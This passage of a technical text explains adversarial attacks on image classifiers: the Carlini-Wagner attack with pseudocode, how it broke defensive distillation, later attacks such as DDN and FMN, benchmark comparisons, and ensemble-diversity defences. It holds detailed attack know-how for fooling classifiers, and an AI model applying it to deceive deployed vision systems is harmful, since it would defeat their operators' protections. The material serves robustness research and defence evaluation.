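The short distances for f₂, f₃ and f₄ are misleading because these objectives succeeded mainly on the easy cases. Among the four that always succeeded, the logit difference f₆ gave the smallest perturbations and cross-entropy the largest, by 25 to 29%. All the distances are larger than those reported for the finished attack on MNIST (1.76 for random targets). Carlini and Wagner do not explain the difference, so the figures are useful only for comparing the objectives with one another.

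Carlini and Wagner explain the advantage of logits by observing that the target's logit rises almost linearly as the input moves from an image to its adversarial example. On 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found correlations above 0.9. Softmax bends this line into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability hardly changes at first and then rises steeply. An objective such as f₄ therefore needs an enormous c to get the attack started, and this c is far too large once the curve steepens. When they tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average c for f₄ was a million. The logit difference falls at a fairly steady rate, so one value of c can suit the whole path.

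Carlini and Wagner apply the same reasoning to cross-entropy, but it fits less well there. When the target's probability p_t is close to zero, the slope of −log p_t with respect to the target's logit is close to −1, so the logarithm undoes most of the flattening. The weaker result for cross-entropy must have another cause too.

The finished attack uses f₆ with one extra parameter, κ:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

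If the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the target is fox, then f is 1.9. The untargeted version uses the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, again with a floor at −κ. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, lists this logit-margin loss as one of the three losses that most current attacks use.

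### Confidence and transfer

With κ = 0, the attack's misclassification loss stops falling at the decision boundary. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, which produces a more confident error and a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to measure distances and higher values to study transfer.

To test transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models, each on half of the training data, and made adversarial examples on the first. The share that also fooled the second rose roughly linearly with the confidence parameter κ and reached nearly 100% at κ = 20. An attacker who can see only one member of an ensemble could likewise raise κ, accepting larger perturbations for a better chance of fooling the other members.

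### Keeping the pixels valid

The altered picture must keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping the values after each step can disrupt optimisers that use information from earlier steps, because the clipped point is not the one they calculated. If the clipping is instead part of the objective, a value that has moved far outside the range has a gradient of zero, which gives the optimiser no indication that bringing it back would help.

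Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems with a change of variables. The attack adjusts an unrestricted number wᵢ for each pixel value and calculates the pixel value from it:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big).$$

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value lies between 0 and 1. A pixel value of 0.9 corresponds to a w of about 1.10. Increasing w by one raises the pixel value to 0.985, and increasing it by one more raises it to 0.998, so the value approaches 1 without crossing it. Exactly black or white pixels would need an infinite w, which the implementation avoids by scaling the pixel values slightly.

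The change of variables contributes less to the attack's strength than its fame suggests. With f₆ and random targets, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. Ordinary gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable, all found equally good solutions. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam because it found them much faster. It came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, but they ran it for 10,000 steps to be thorough.

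### The search over c

The best c differs from picture to picture, so Carlini and Wagner use a modified binary search to look for the smallest one that produces an adversarial example. The search lowers c after a success and raises it after a failure. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance at the best c in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

The complete L2 attack, for a single starting point, looks like this:

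```
input: picture x, target class t, confidence κ,
       number of search rounds R, steps per round N

low ← 0;  high ← none;  c ← small starting value;  best ← none

repeat R times:
    w ← values for which ½(tanh(w) + 1) is (almost) x
    success ← false

    repeat N times:
        x' ← ½(tanh(w) + 1)
        gap ← (highest logit other than t) − (logit of t), at x'
        if gap ≤ −κ:
            success ← true
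            if x' is closer to x than best:  best ← x'
        objective ← ‖x' − x‖₂² + c · max(gap, −κ)
        w ← w after one Adam step that lowers the objective

    if success:  high ← c      (try a smaller c)
    else:        low ← c       (try a larger c)
    if high exists:  c ← (low + high) / 2
    else:            c ← 10 · c

return best, with each pixel value rounded to a multiple of 1/255
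```

Gradient descent can still end in a poor local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner restart the search from several random points near the original picture. They draw these points from a ball around the original whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, since a more distant example would be no improvement.

A stored picture allows only 256 levels per pixel value, so the attack's output must be rounded. The perturbations are so small that rounding to the nearest level can undo the attack. When this happens, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until the picture is adversarial again. The search never failed in Carlini and Wagner's experiments.

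### The L0 and L∞ versions

The L0 norm counts changed pixels, so it has no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead runs their L2 attack repeatedly, at first allowing every pixel to change. At the resulting adversarial example, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f for that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed. It restores the pixel that contributed least to its original value, fixes it there and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last set of pixels for which the attack succeeded.

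Dropping the pixel with the smallest change, instead of using the estimate, led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. Each round starts from the previous solution, which saves many steps. The attack cannot shrink the final set of changed pixels any further, but a different, smaller set may exist.

An earlier L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), starts with an empty set of pixels to change and adds to it. For random targets on MNIST, JSMA changed an average of 56 pixels when it used logits and 45 when it used probabilities, compared with 16 for the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. JSMA was also impractical on ImageNet because it examines pairs of pixel values, and a large photograph has about 2³⁶ such pairs.

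The L∞ norm has a gradient, but only for the pixel value with the largest change. If two changes are nearly equal, gradient descent reduces the larger one while the other grows, and then the two swap roles. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\, f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0).$$

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds an adversarial example with all changes below τ, it lowers τ by 10% and continues from there. τ reaches about 0.01 after 44 reductions. Both this version and the L0 version begin with a very small c and double it until the attack succeeds.

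Carlini and Wagner advised defence designers to concentrate on L2, arguing that a defence that stops their L2 attack will also stop their L0 and L∞ attacks. Later measurements give little support to this. In the CIFAR-10 rankings that Scionis and colleagues compiled with newer attacks, the most robust of 20 defences under L2 ranked twelfth under L∞.

### Comparison with DeepFool and the gradient sign attacks

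DeepFool was the strongest L2 attack when Carlini and Wagner published theirs. It treats the network as if it were linear, calculates the nearest point on a class boundary, steps towards it and repeats from there. In the linear example above, a single step of −5 · (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8) gives the exact answer. On a real network, it stops at the first adversarial example it finds and does not look for a closer one.

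The table gives average L2 distances. DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so the fair comparison is with the easiest target class.

| Data set | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack reached even the hardest target class with a smaller change to the image than DeepFool needed to reach any wrong class. The advantage was smaller on MNIST, where DeepFool's changes were about 1.6 times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's changes for the easiest target. Part of the advantage comes from running more searches. The Carlini-Wagner figures for the easiest target are the best results from separate attacks on every wrong class, or on 100 randomly chosen wrong classes for ImageNet,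 while DeepFool searches only once.

The L∞ results were much closer. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the average change was 0.013 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.014 for the iterative gradient sign attack. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the iterative gradient sign attack did better, needing a change of 0.0078 against 0.0092 for the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack. This contradicts the original paper's abstract, which describes the new attacks as "often much more effective (and never worse)" than earlier ones. Lowering τ by a tenth at a time can leave the result up to 11% too high, which could account for only part of this 18% gap. The Carlini-Wagner attack did relatively better on harder targets. On ImageNet's least likely classes, it needed a change of 0.01, against 0.03 for the iterative gradient sign attack.

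These gains required more computing time. The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than the iterative gradient sign attack. Carlini and Wagner chose not to publish exact times because they had optimised some programs much more than others. No attack took more than a few minutes per picture, which is fast enough for an attacker but far too slow for adversarial training.

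### The defensive distillation case

Defensive distillation was one of the most promising defences of its time, and the Carlini-Wagner attack became known for breaking it. The defence uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and records its probabilities for the training images. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce these probabilities, also at T = 100. To classify new images, the defender sets the second network's temperature back to 1. The original paper on the defence reported that the success rate of attacks on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

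Carlini and Wagner traced this apparent robustness to the change of temperature. Because training divides the logits by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The average L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. At temperature 1 the logits are no longer divided by 100, so softmax gives the top class a probability of almost exactly one.

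If the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 200, 100 and 10, the third class has a probability of about e⁻¹⁹⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic, this rounds to zero, and so does the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Adversarial examples still existed, but L-BFGS and DeepFool failed because they had no gradient to follow, which is an example of gradient masking.

The logit-margin loss skips the softmax, so large logits do not flatten it. All three Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every picture in the test. The average distances for random targets were as follows, with the L0 row counting pixels:

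| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. Their figures support this better for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances nearly doubled. Some of that increase may be real robustness, and some may reflect a harder search, since each distance is only an upper bound on the minimum. Either way, the defence fell far short of the near-immunity that earlier tests had suggested. Carlini and Wagner also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The success of JSMA fell sharply as the temperature rose, as the defence's inventors had reported, but the average distance under the L2 attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

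In a second attack, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence without using its gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and tried them on the distilled one. At κ = 40, nearly all the examples transferred. Carlini and Wagner recommend this test for any defence because it works even when the defence blocks gradients completely.

The earlier attacks failed against defensive distillation for different reasons. The variant of JSMA that uses logits failed because it gives a change in an irrelevant logit the same weight as a change in a leading one. The fast gradient sign method failed even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T to restore its gradients, and they could not explain why.

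### What makes the attack strong

When Carlini and Wagner gave the older L-BFGS attack the logit-margin loss, it stopped failing on distilled networks. The loss therefore made the difference there, and neither tanh nor Adam was necessary. Finding adversarial examples close to the original picture also depends on many iterations and on a search for c that suits each picture. An attack called "Carlini-Wagner" that lacks these properties can be weaker than another attack that has them.

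Several settings weaken it:

- A fixed c that is too small makes the attack stop before the boundary. In the linear example, a tester who used only c = 0.2 would record a failure, although an adversarial example exists at a distance of 1.
- A fixed c that is too large usually produces an adversarial example, but one further away than necessary. If the tester then counts only examples within a budget ε, the model looks more robust than it is.
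- Too few steps leave the search unfinished, especially for difficult targets.
- A loss on probabilities brings back the flat gradients that defeated earlier attacks.
- A κ above zero helps transfer but enlarges the perturbation, so it does not belong in a test of minimum distance.
- Aiming at one random class is harder than necessary if any wrong label would do. On CIFAR-10, it roughly doubled the average L2 distance.
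- Some programs return the last point they visited instead of the closest adversarial example. Cinà and colleagues, who credit Pintor and colleagues (2022) with identifying the problem, corrected for it in their comparison.

The number of steps has a large effect on the attack's success rate. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) compared the full L2 attack, which tries nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps each, to a version limited to 100 steps in total. The short version's success rate dropped noticeably when the target was the least likely class. Evaluators often shorten the attack to save time, so published results should include the number of steps and search rounds.

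### Elastic-net, DDN and FMN

Later attacks kept the aim of a minimum perturbation and changed how the search handles distance. The elastic-net attack stays closest to the original. It uses the same f and adds an L1 term to the distance:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\, f(x+\delta) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

With β = 0, the elastic-net problem is the Carlini-Wagner L2 problem. A larger β favours perturbations that leave many pixels unchanged, because the L1 penalty grows at the same rate from the first small change to a pixel onwards, whereas the squared L2 penalty is almost zero for very small changes. To make use of the L1 term, the optimiser sets changes below a certain size to exactly zero after each step. Elastic-net still needs a search over c.

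The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) does not use c. At each step, it uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction and sets the length separately. If the current picture is adversarial, the attack shortens the perturbation by a small percentage; otherwise, it lengthens it. In the linear example, every step would point along (−0.6, −0.8), and the length would settle close to 1. DDN adjusts the distance throughout a single run, whereas Carlini-Wagner starts a new run for each c.

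This saves a great deal of computation. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* reports that on MNIST, DDN came within 5% of the Carlini-Wagner distance after 100 iterations, whereas the full Carlini-Wagner attack needed 54,007. The two attacks performed similarly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and DDN found smaller perturbations on ImageNet even with 100 iterations. When both attacks were limited to 100 iterations, DDN always did better. The experimenters tuned the Carlini-Wagner attack's settings for each data set but left DDN's unchanged, so the comparison did not favour DDN.

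The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. It stores the smallest successful perturbation so far. After each success it shrinks the permitted radius towards the size of that perturbation, and after each failure it expands the radius. The adjustments become smaller as the run proceeds, so the radius settles.

### Present standing

Cinà and colleagues ran five libraries' versions of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack against five CIFAR-10 models. The scores below show how close each version's perturbations came to the smallest found by any tested attack, and 100 is the best possible score. The last column gives the average score across the five models.

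| Attack and library | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Gradient-obfuscating defence | Adversarial training with augmented data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
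| Carlini-Wagner, ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| FMN, AdvLib | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |

The choice of library changes the score by more than 30 points on the undefended model and by 50 on the third model, partly because the libraries use their allowance of calculations differently. ART's version calculates the gradients of the two logits separately, so it uses far more of its allowance on gradients and completes fewer steps. On the undefended model, the TorchAttacks version stopped after about a fifth of the calculations it was allowed.

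DDN ranked first in L2, and no version of Carlini-Wagner reached the top five, partly because each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total. The experimenters had to reduce the Carlini-Wagner attack's usual 10,000 steps per value of c to fit this limit. The best Carlini-Wagner versions still came within three points of the leader on the undefended model. The gap was much wider on the certified defence, where the best Carlini-Wagner score was 60.3 and DDN reached 88.7.

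The L∞ version did worse. ART's implementation was among the five lowest-scoring L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. AdvLib's implementation scored 94.9 on one adversarially trained model and 0.6 on another, although it found an adversarial example for every picture on both. On the second model, those examples were much further from the originals than necessary, so a 100% success rate with no limit on distance is weak evidence that an attack is good.

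In L1 tests, Foolbox's version of the elastic-net attack came fifth on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while ART's was among the five weakest on CIFAR-10. FMN came second in L0 tests on both data sets. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so its size does not determine the step size, and that the top attack in each norm reduces its step size during the run. Few of the leading attacks use Adam.

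By 2026, at least one major evaluation had omitted the attack. Scionis and colleagues built their tests from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks that included DDN and FMN but not Carlini-Wagner or elastic-net, and they give no reason for the omission. Their procedure for dividing a limited number of queries among the seven never selected DDN, though this may only mean that other attacks found the same perturbations with fewer queries. It did select FMN for the L0, L1 and L∞ tests.

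The attack's loss has held up better than the attack itself. A common successor to the loss, the difference-of-logits ratio, divides the margin by another difference between logits, so multiplying every logit by 100, as distillation did, leaves it unchanged. Cinà and colleagues compared two implementations of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on ImageNet. The implementation using this ratio as its loss scored 95.9 in L2 and 97.0 in L∞, while the one using cross-entropy scored 36.2 and 39.1. The implementations may differ in other ways, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

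## Diversity among the members of an ensemble

Identical networks make identical mistakes, so an ensemble of copies is no harder to fool than a single copy. Researchers have therefore tried to train members that differ from one another. Their argument has four steps:

1. To fool the ensemble, an attacker must change its combined answer, which usually means fooling several members.
2. Adversarial examples transfer between similar models, so an example that fools one member of an ordinary ensemble tends to fool the rest.
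3. Members that differ in the right way have fewer adversarial examples in common, so fewer examples transfer.
4. A diverse ensemble is therefore hard to fool.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies this argument to the members' predictions, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) applies it to the members' gradients.

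An attacker must change the ensemble's combined answer, although under logit averaging, badly fooling one member can be enough. There is ample evidence that adversarial examples transfer between similar models. Whether diversity reduces transfer depends on the kind of diversity, and some kinds hardly reduce it. Even low transfer protects the ensemble only if the attacker makes an example for one member and hopes that it fools the others. A white-box attacker can target all the members together, and may succeed even if examples made for one member almost never transfer.

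### Two linear members

A linear example separates the two kinds of attacker. Two members each have a margin of 1 on some picture, and their margins change at a rate given by gradients g₁ and g₂, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. If the members have the same rival class, averaging their logits also averages their margins, and a perturbation δ changes the ensemble's margin to

$$\bar m(\delta) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(g_1 + g_2)\cdot\delta, \qquad \big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(g_1+g_2)\big\|_2 = \cos(\theta/2).$$

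The smallest L2 change that brings the average margin to zero is 1/cos(θ/2). An attacker who follows only the first member's gradient lowers this margin more slowly and needs a change of 1/cos²(θ/2).

| Angle θ | Member 2's margin once member 1 reaches zero | Change needed, following both gradients | Change needed, following member 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
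| 90° | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 120° | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 150° | 1.87 | 3.86 | 14.9 |

When the two members' gradients are at 90°, the smallest perturbation that defeats member 1 does not transfer to member 2, which keeps its full margin. An attacker who uses both gradients still needs a perturbation only 41% larger than for a single member. A tester who attacks one member at a time would report twice the single-member distance at 90° and four times at 120°, when the true multiples are 1.41 and 2.

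If the gradients of an ensemble's N members are all at right angles to each other, the average gradient has length 1/√N, so the smallest change that defeats the ensemble is √N. Following one member's gradient alone would take a change of N. With nine such members, the smallest change is therefore three times as large as for a single member, but an attack on one member would make it look nine times as large. If there are only two classes, majority voting gives less protection in this example, because the attacker has to defeat only five of the nine members, which takes a change of √5, or about 2.24.

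A gain of √N is small in absolute terms when the members are weak. In Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 tests, attacks on an undefended network needed an average L2 change of only 0.17 for the easiest target class. Three orthogonal members of that strength would raise this to 0.29. Reaching the usual budget of 0.5 would take nine such members, or a single network for which the required change is three times as large.

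Angles above 90° could give larger gains, but gradients can only be so far apart. Among N gradients, at least one pair must have a cosine of −1/(N−1) or more, so the smallest angle between any two is at most 120° for three gradients and about 104° for five. At that limit, gradients of equal length sum to zero, and the averaged linear classifier gives the same output for every input, whether cat or dog. Accurate linear members must therefore have some direction in common, which an attacker can use.

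### Where the linear picture fails

The benefit of perpendicular gradients depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, the smallest L∞ change that succeeds is the margin divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose two members each have a margin of 1, and each responds to a different pixel value, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). An L∞ attacker can change both values by the full budget. The average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), whose absolute values add up to 1, so a change of 1 defeats the ensemble, just as it defeats either member alone. If the gradients are instead (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the second components cancel in the average, and the ensemble requires twice the L∞ change that either member alone does. The angle is 90° in both cases. Since most tests of diverse ensembles use L∞ budgets, a tester cannot tell from a measured angle how much protection to expect.

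Real classifiers also have more than two classes, which can help the defender. If an attack makes three members each assign a probability of 0.7 to a different wrong class and 0.3 to the correct one, every member is wrong. But an ensemble that averages their probabilities is still right, because the average is 0.3 for the correct class and only about 0.23 for each wrong one. To fool the ensemble, the attacker must steer the members towards a common wrong class or lower the correct class's probability further.

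The most serious problem is curvature, meaning that a network's gradient changes direction as the input changes. If each member's gradient can change by up to ten times the distance the input moves, two unit gradients at a right angle could become parallel within a distance of 0.08. An iterative attack could exploit this, but FGSM could not.

### Diversity of predictions: ADP

Pang and colleagues' method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, asks the members to agree on the correct class and disagree about which wrong classes are plausible. For a training picture with label y, it takes each member's probabilities, removes the entry for y and scales the rest to length 1. With the resulting vectors v₁ to v_N as the columns of a matrix V, the diversity is

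$$D = \det(V^{\top} V).$$

This determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 1 if they are all at right angles and 0 if one of them is a combination of the others. For two members it equals 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between them. Suppose both members give the correct class 0.7 and divide the rest among three wrong classes:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Diversity D |
|---|---|---|
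| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.3, 0, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0 | 1 |

The training loss rewards this diversity and the entropy H of the averaged probabilities p̄, which is larger when they are more spread out:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_y^{(i)} \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta \log D, \qquad H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k .$$

Pang and colleagues prove that, without the entropy term, the diversity term has no effect on the ideal solution. The diversity term ignores how much probability the wrong classes receive in total, so the members can keep cross-entropy low by giving those classes almost none. The entropy term makes the members leave some probability on the wrong classes. When the number of wrong classes is a multiple of the number of members, the ideal solution gives each member a separate, equal share of those classes. With three members,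 ten classes and their choice of α = 2, the correct class gets a probability of about 0.59 by their equation, and each member spreads the remaining 0.41 over three wrong classes to which the other members give zero probability.

ADP has little effect on ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the individual members' error rose from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%, while the ensemble's error fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%. However, the loss controls only the predictions on training images. It does not directly constrain the members' gradients or how the predictions change when an attacker alters the input.

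### Diversity of gradients: GAL

Kariyappa and Qureshi work on the gradients directly. They start from the cosine similarity between two members' loss gradients. Their rating for a whole ensemble is its coherence, the largest cosine among all pairs of members, so a lower rating means more diversity. A maximum is awkward to train on, so they use a smooth stand-in, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

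$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{1 \le a < b \le N} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x L_a, \nabla_x L_b)\big).$$

Training minimises the members' average cross-entropy plus 0.5 times this term. *Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a plain sum of the cosines, and also trains the members to rely on different internal features.

The choice of formula affects how heavily training penalises one closely aligned pair compared with several loosely aligned ones. If three members have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0 and 0, the sum is 0.9 and the coherence is 0.9. If all three cosines are 0.3, the sum is unchanged but the coherence is only 0.3. GAL is 1.50 in the first case and 1.40 in the second, so it penalises the closely aligned pair only slightly more.

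*Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) criticises GAL for ignoring the geometric limit on how far gradients can spread and for leaving their sizes unbalanced. The linear example shows why size matters. If member 2's margin and gradient are both three times as large as member 1's, member 2 is no more robust than member 1 on its own, but it dominates the average. When the gradients are at 90°, a change of 1.26 is then enough to fool the ensemble, compared with 1.41 when the gradients are equal in size, although the cosine is the same in both cases.

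### Diversity of vulnerable features: DVERGE

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, look for the features that make each member vulnerable. They build on the idea that networks rely partly on patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person, and that a small perturbation can change. To extract such a pattern, they take a picture x with label y and an unrelated picture x_s with label y_s, and solve

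$$x'_i = \arg\min_z \big\|f_i^{\,l}(z) - f_i^{\,l}(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where f_i^l is the output of hidden layer l in member i. The result still looks like x_s to a person, but member i processes it much as it processes x. If x shows a dog and x_s a ship, x'_i is a ship that member i takes for a dog.

The diversity of two members i and j is the average loss that each has for the label y on the other's altered pictures:

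$$d(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_j(x'_i, y) + L_i(x'_j, y)\big].$$

A low value means that member j also classifies the ship altered for member i as a dog, so the two have the same weakness. This value has no upper limit, and maximising it directly could make training diverge. DVERGE instead trains each member to assign the original labels to pictures altered for the other members, so member j learns to classify the altered ship as a ship.

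The procedure resembles adversarial training, but it aims to make each member resist perturbations made for the others, and a member may keep weaknesses of its own. Keeping them helps accuracy on clean pictures, because the fragile patterns behind them are useful for classification, but it also leaves every member vulnerable to an attacker who knows that member.

### Similar gradients and smooth losses: TRS

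*TRS* (2021) proves that right angles between gradients cannot guarantee low transfer unless the losses are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly with the input. Suppose a targeted attack changes the input by at most ε in L2. Let θ be the smallest angle between the two members' gradients at any input, B the largest length of either gradient, and M the largest rate at which either gradient changes. With ξ₁ and ξ₂ the members' average losses on clean data and ℓ the lowest loss that either assigns to the target class on a clean input, the probability that both members give the target class is at most

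$$\frac{\xi_1 + \xi_2}{\ell - \varepsilon B\,\big(1 + \cos(\theta/2)\big) - M\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. The factor cos(θ/2) is the one from the linear example.

An example with invented values shows how little the angle between the gradients affects the bound. With ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.2, ℓ = 4, ε = 0.1, B = 10 and M = 50, the bound is 13.3% for parallel gradients and 11.2% for orthogonal ones. Halving B and M while keeping the gradients parallel lowers the bound to 7.3%. The proof relies on the fact that no perturbation can point along two very different gradients at once, so the bound should also cover an attacker who aims at both members. The bound certifies real networks only if someone can establish B and M for them, which is difficult.

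The resulting method, transferability reduced smooth (TRS) training, penalises the absolute value of the cosine between each pair of gradients. A penalty on the plain cosine would be lowest when two members had exactly opposite gradients, which would make them contradict each other. TRS also penalises the gradients' lengths, which are easier to control than M. It uses a PGD-style search to find the point near each training picture where the gradients are longest, and shortens them there. *TRS* reports that penalising the lengths only at the training picture gave weaker ensembles.

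### How much transfers between members

To measure transfer inside an ensemble, a tester makes adversarial examples for each member separately and tries them on all the others. The results form a table in which row i and column j hold

$$T_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C_j(x + \delta_i(x)) \neq y\,\big],$$

where δ_i(x) is the perturbation made for member i and C_j is member j's answer. The diagonal gives each member's failure rate under a direct attack and the other entries give transfer. The tester uses only pictures that every member labels correctly at first, since otherwise ordinary mistakes would count as transfer.

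Yang and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples transferred between the members of an ensemble, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They used PGD with 50 steps of ε/5, five random starts and an L∞ budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. Each ensemble had three ResNet-20 members, which are small 20-layer networks. Between 60% and 70% of examples transferred between ADP's members. In the GAL ensemble, two of the three members remained very similar, with more than 80% of examples transferring between them. In the DVERGE ensemble, only 3 to 6% transferred.

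Pang and colleagues had found that ADP substantially reduced transfer in their tests at a budget of 0.05. The results may disagree because the attacks differed in strength. A weak attack produces examples that barely fool one member and are less likely to fool another.

Average diversity across all pairs of members can hide a pair that shares many vulnerabilities. When Yang and colleagues trained a five-member DVERGE ensemble with larger perturbations than they recommend for an ensemble of that size, most pairs became more diverse, but 79% of the adversarial examples made for the second member also fooled the fourth. Under majority voting, an attack on the second member would therefore often change two of the five votes.

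### The tests of ADP

Pang and colleagues tested ADP with many white-box attacks. FGSM used a single step, while the basic iterative method, PGD and the momentum method each used ten steps of size ε/10. The Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks each ran for 1,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks.

| Attack | Setting | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
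|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.02 | 36.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| Basic iterative | ε = 0.01 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| PGD | ε = 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| PGD | ε = 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Momentum | ε = 0.01 | 23.8% | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | c = 0.001 | 71.3% | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | c = 0.01 | 45.2% | 50.3% | 54.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | c = 0.1 | 18.8% | 19.2% | 25.6% |
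| Elastic-net | c = 1 | 17.5% | 64.5% | 67.3% |
| Elastic-net | c = 5 | 2.4% | 23.4% | 29.6% |

Most of the apparent gain came from the entropy term. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, it accounted for about 20 of the 25 points, and the explicit reward for diversity added only 5. Pang and colleagues observe that the entropy term alone also produced more diverse predictions than ordinary training, so the experiment does not fully separate the two effects.

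Pang and colleagues describe the Carlini-Wagner constant c as chosen by binary search, but they report a separate accuracy for each of several values, which suggests that c stayed fixed or that the search was too short to have much effect. A complete search should fool an undefended classifier on practically every picture, so an accuracy of 71.3% for an ordinary ensemble means that c was too small. Without a search over c or a distance for each picture, these results provide little evidence about robustness.

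Tramèr and colleagues re-examined ADP in their 2020 study of thirteen defences. They argued that the three iterative gradient attacks were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too. They also noticed that ADP appeared more robust than adversarial training at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%. However, the first figure comes from PGD and the second from the basic iterative method. Under PGD alone, the adversarially trained ensemble was slightly ahead, by 32.8% to 30.4%. ADP did lead under the basic iterative method (31.0% to 27.8%) and the momentum method (35.9% to 32.7%), which was surprising enough to justify a closer look.

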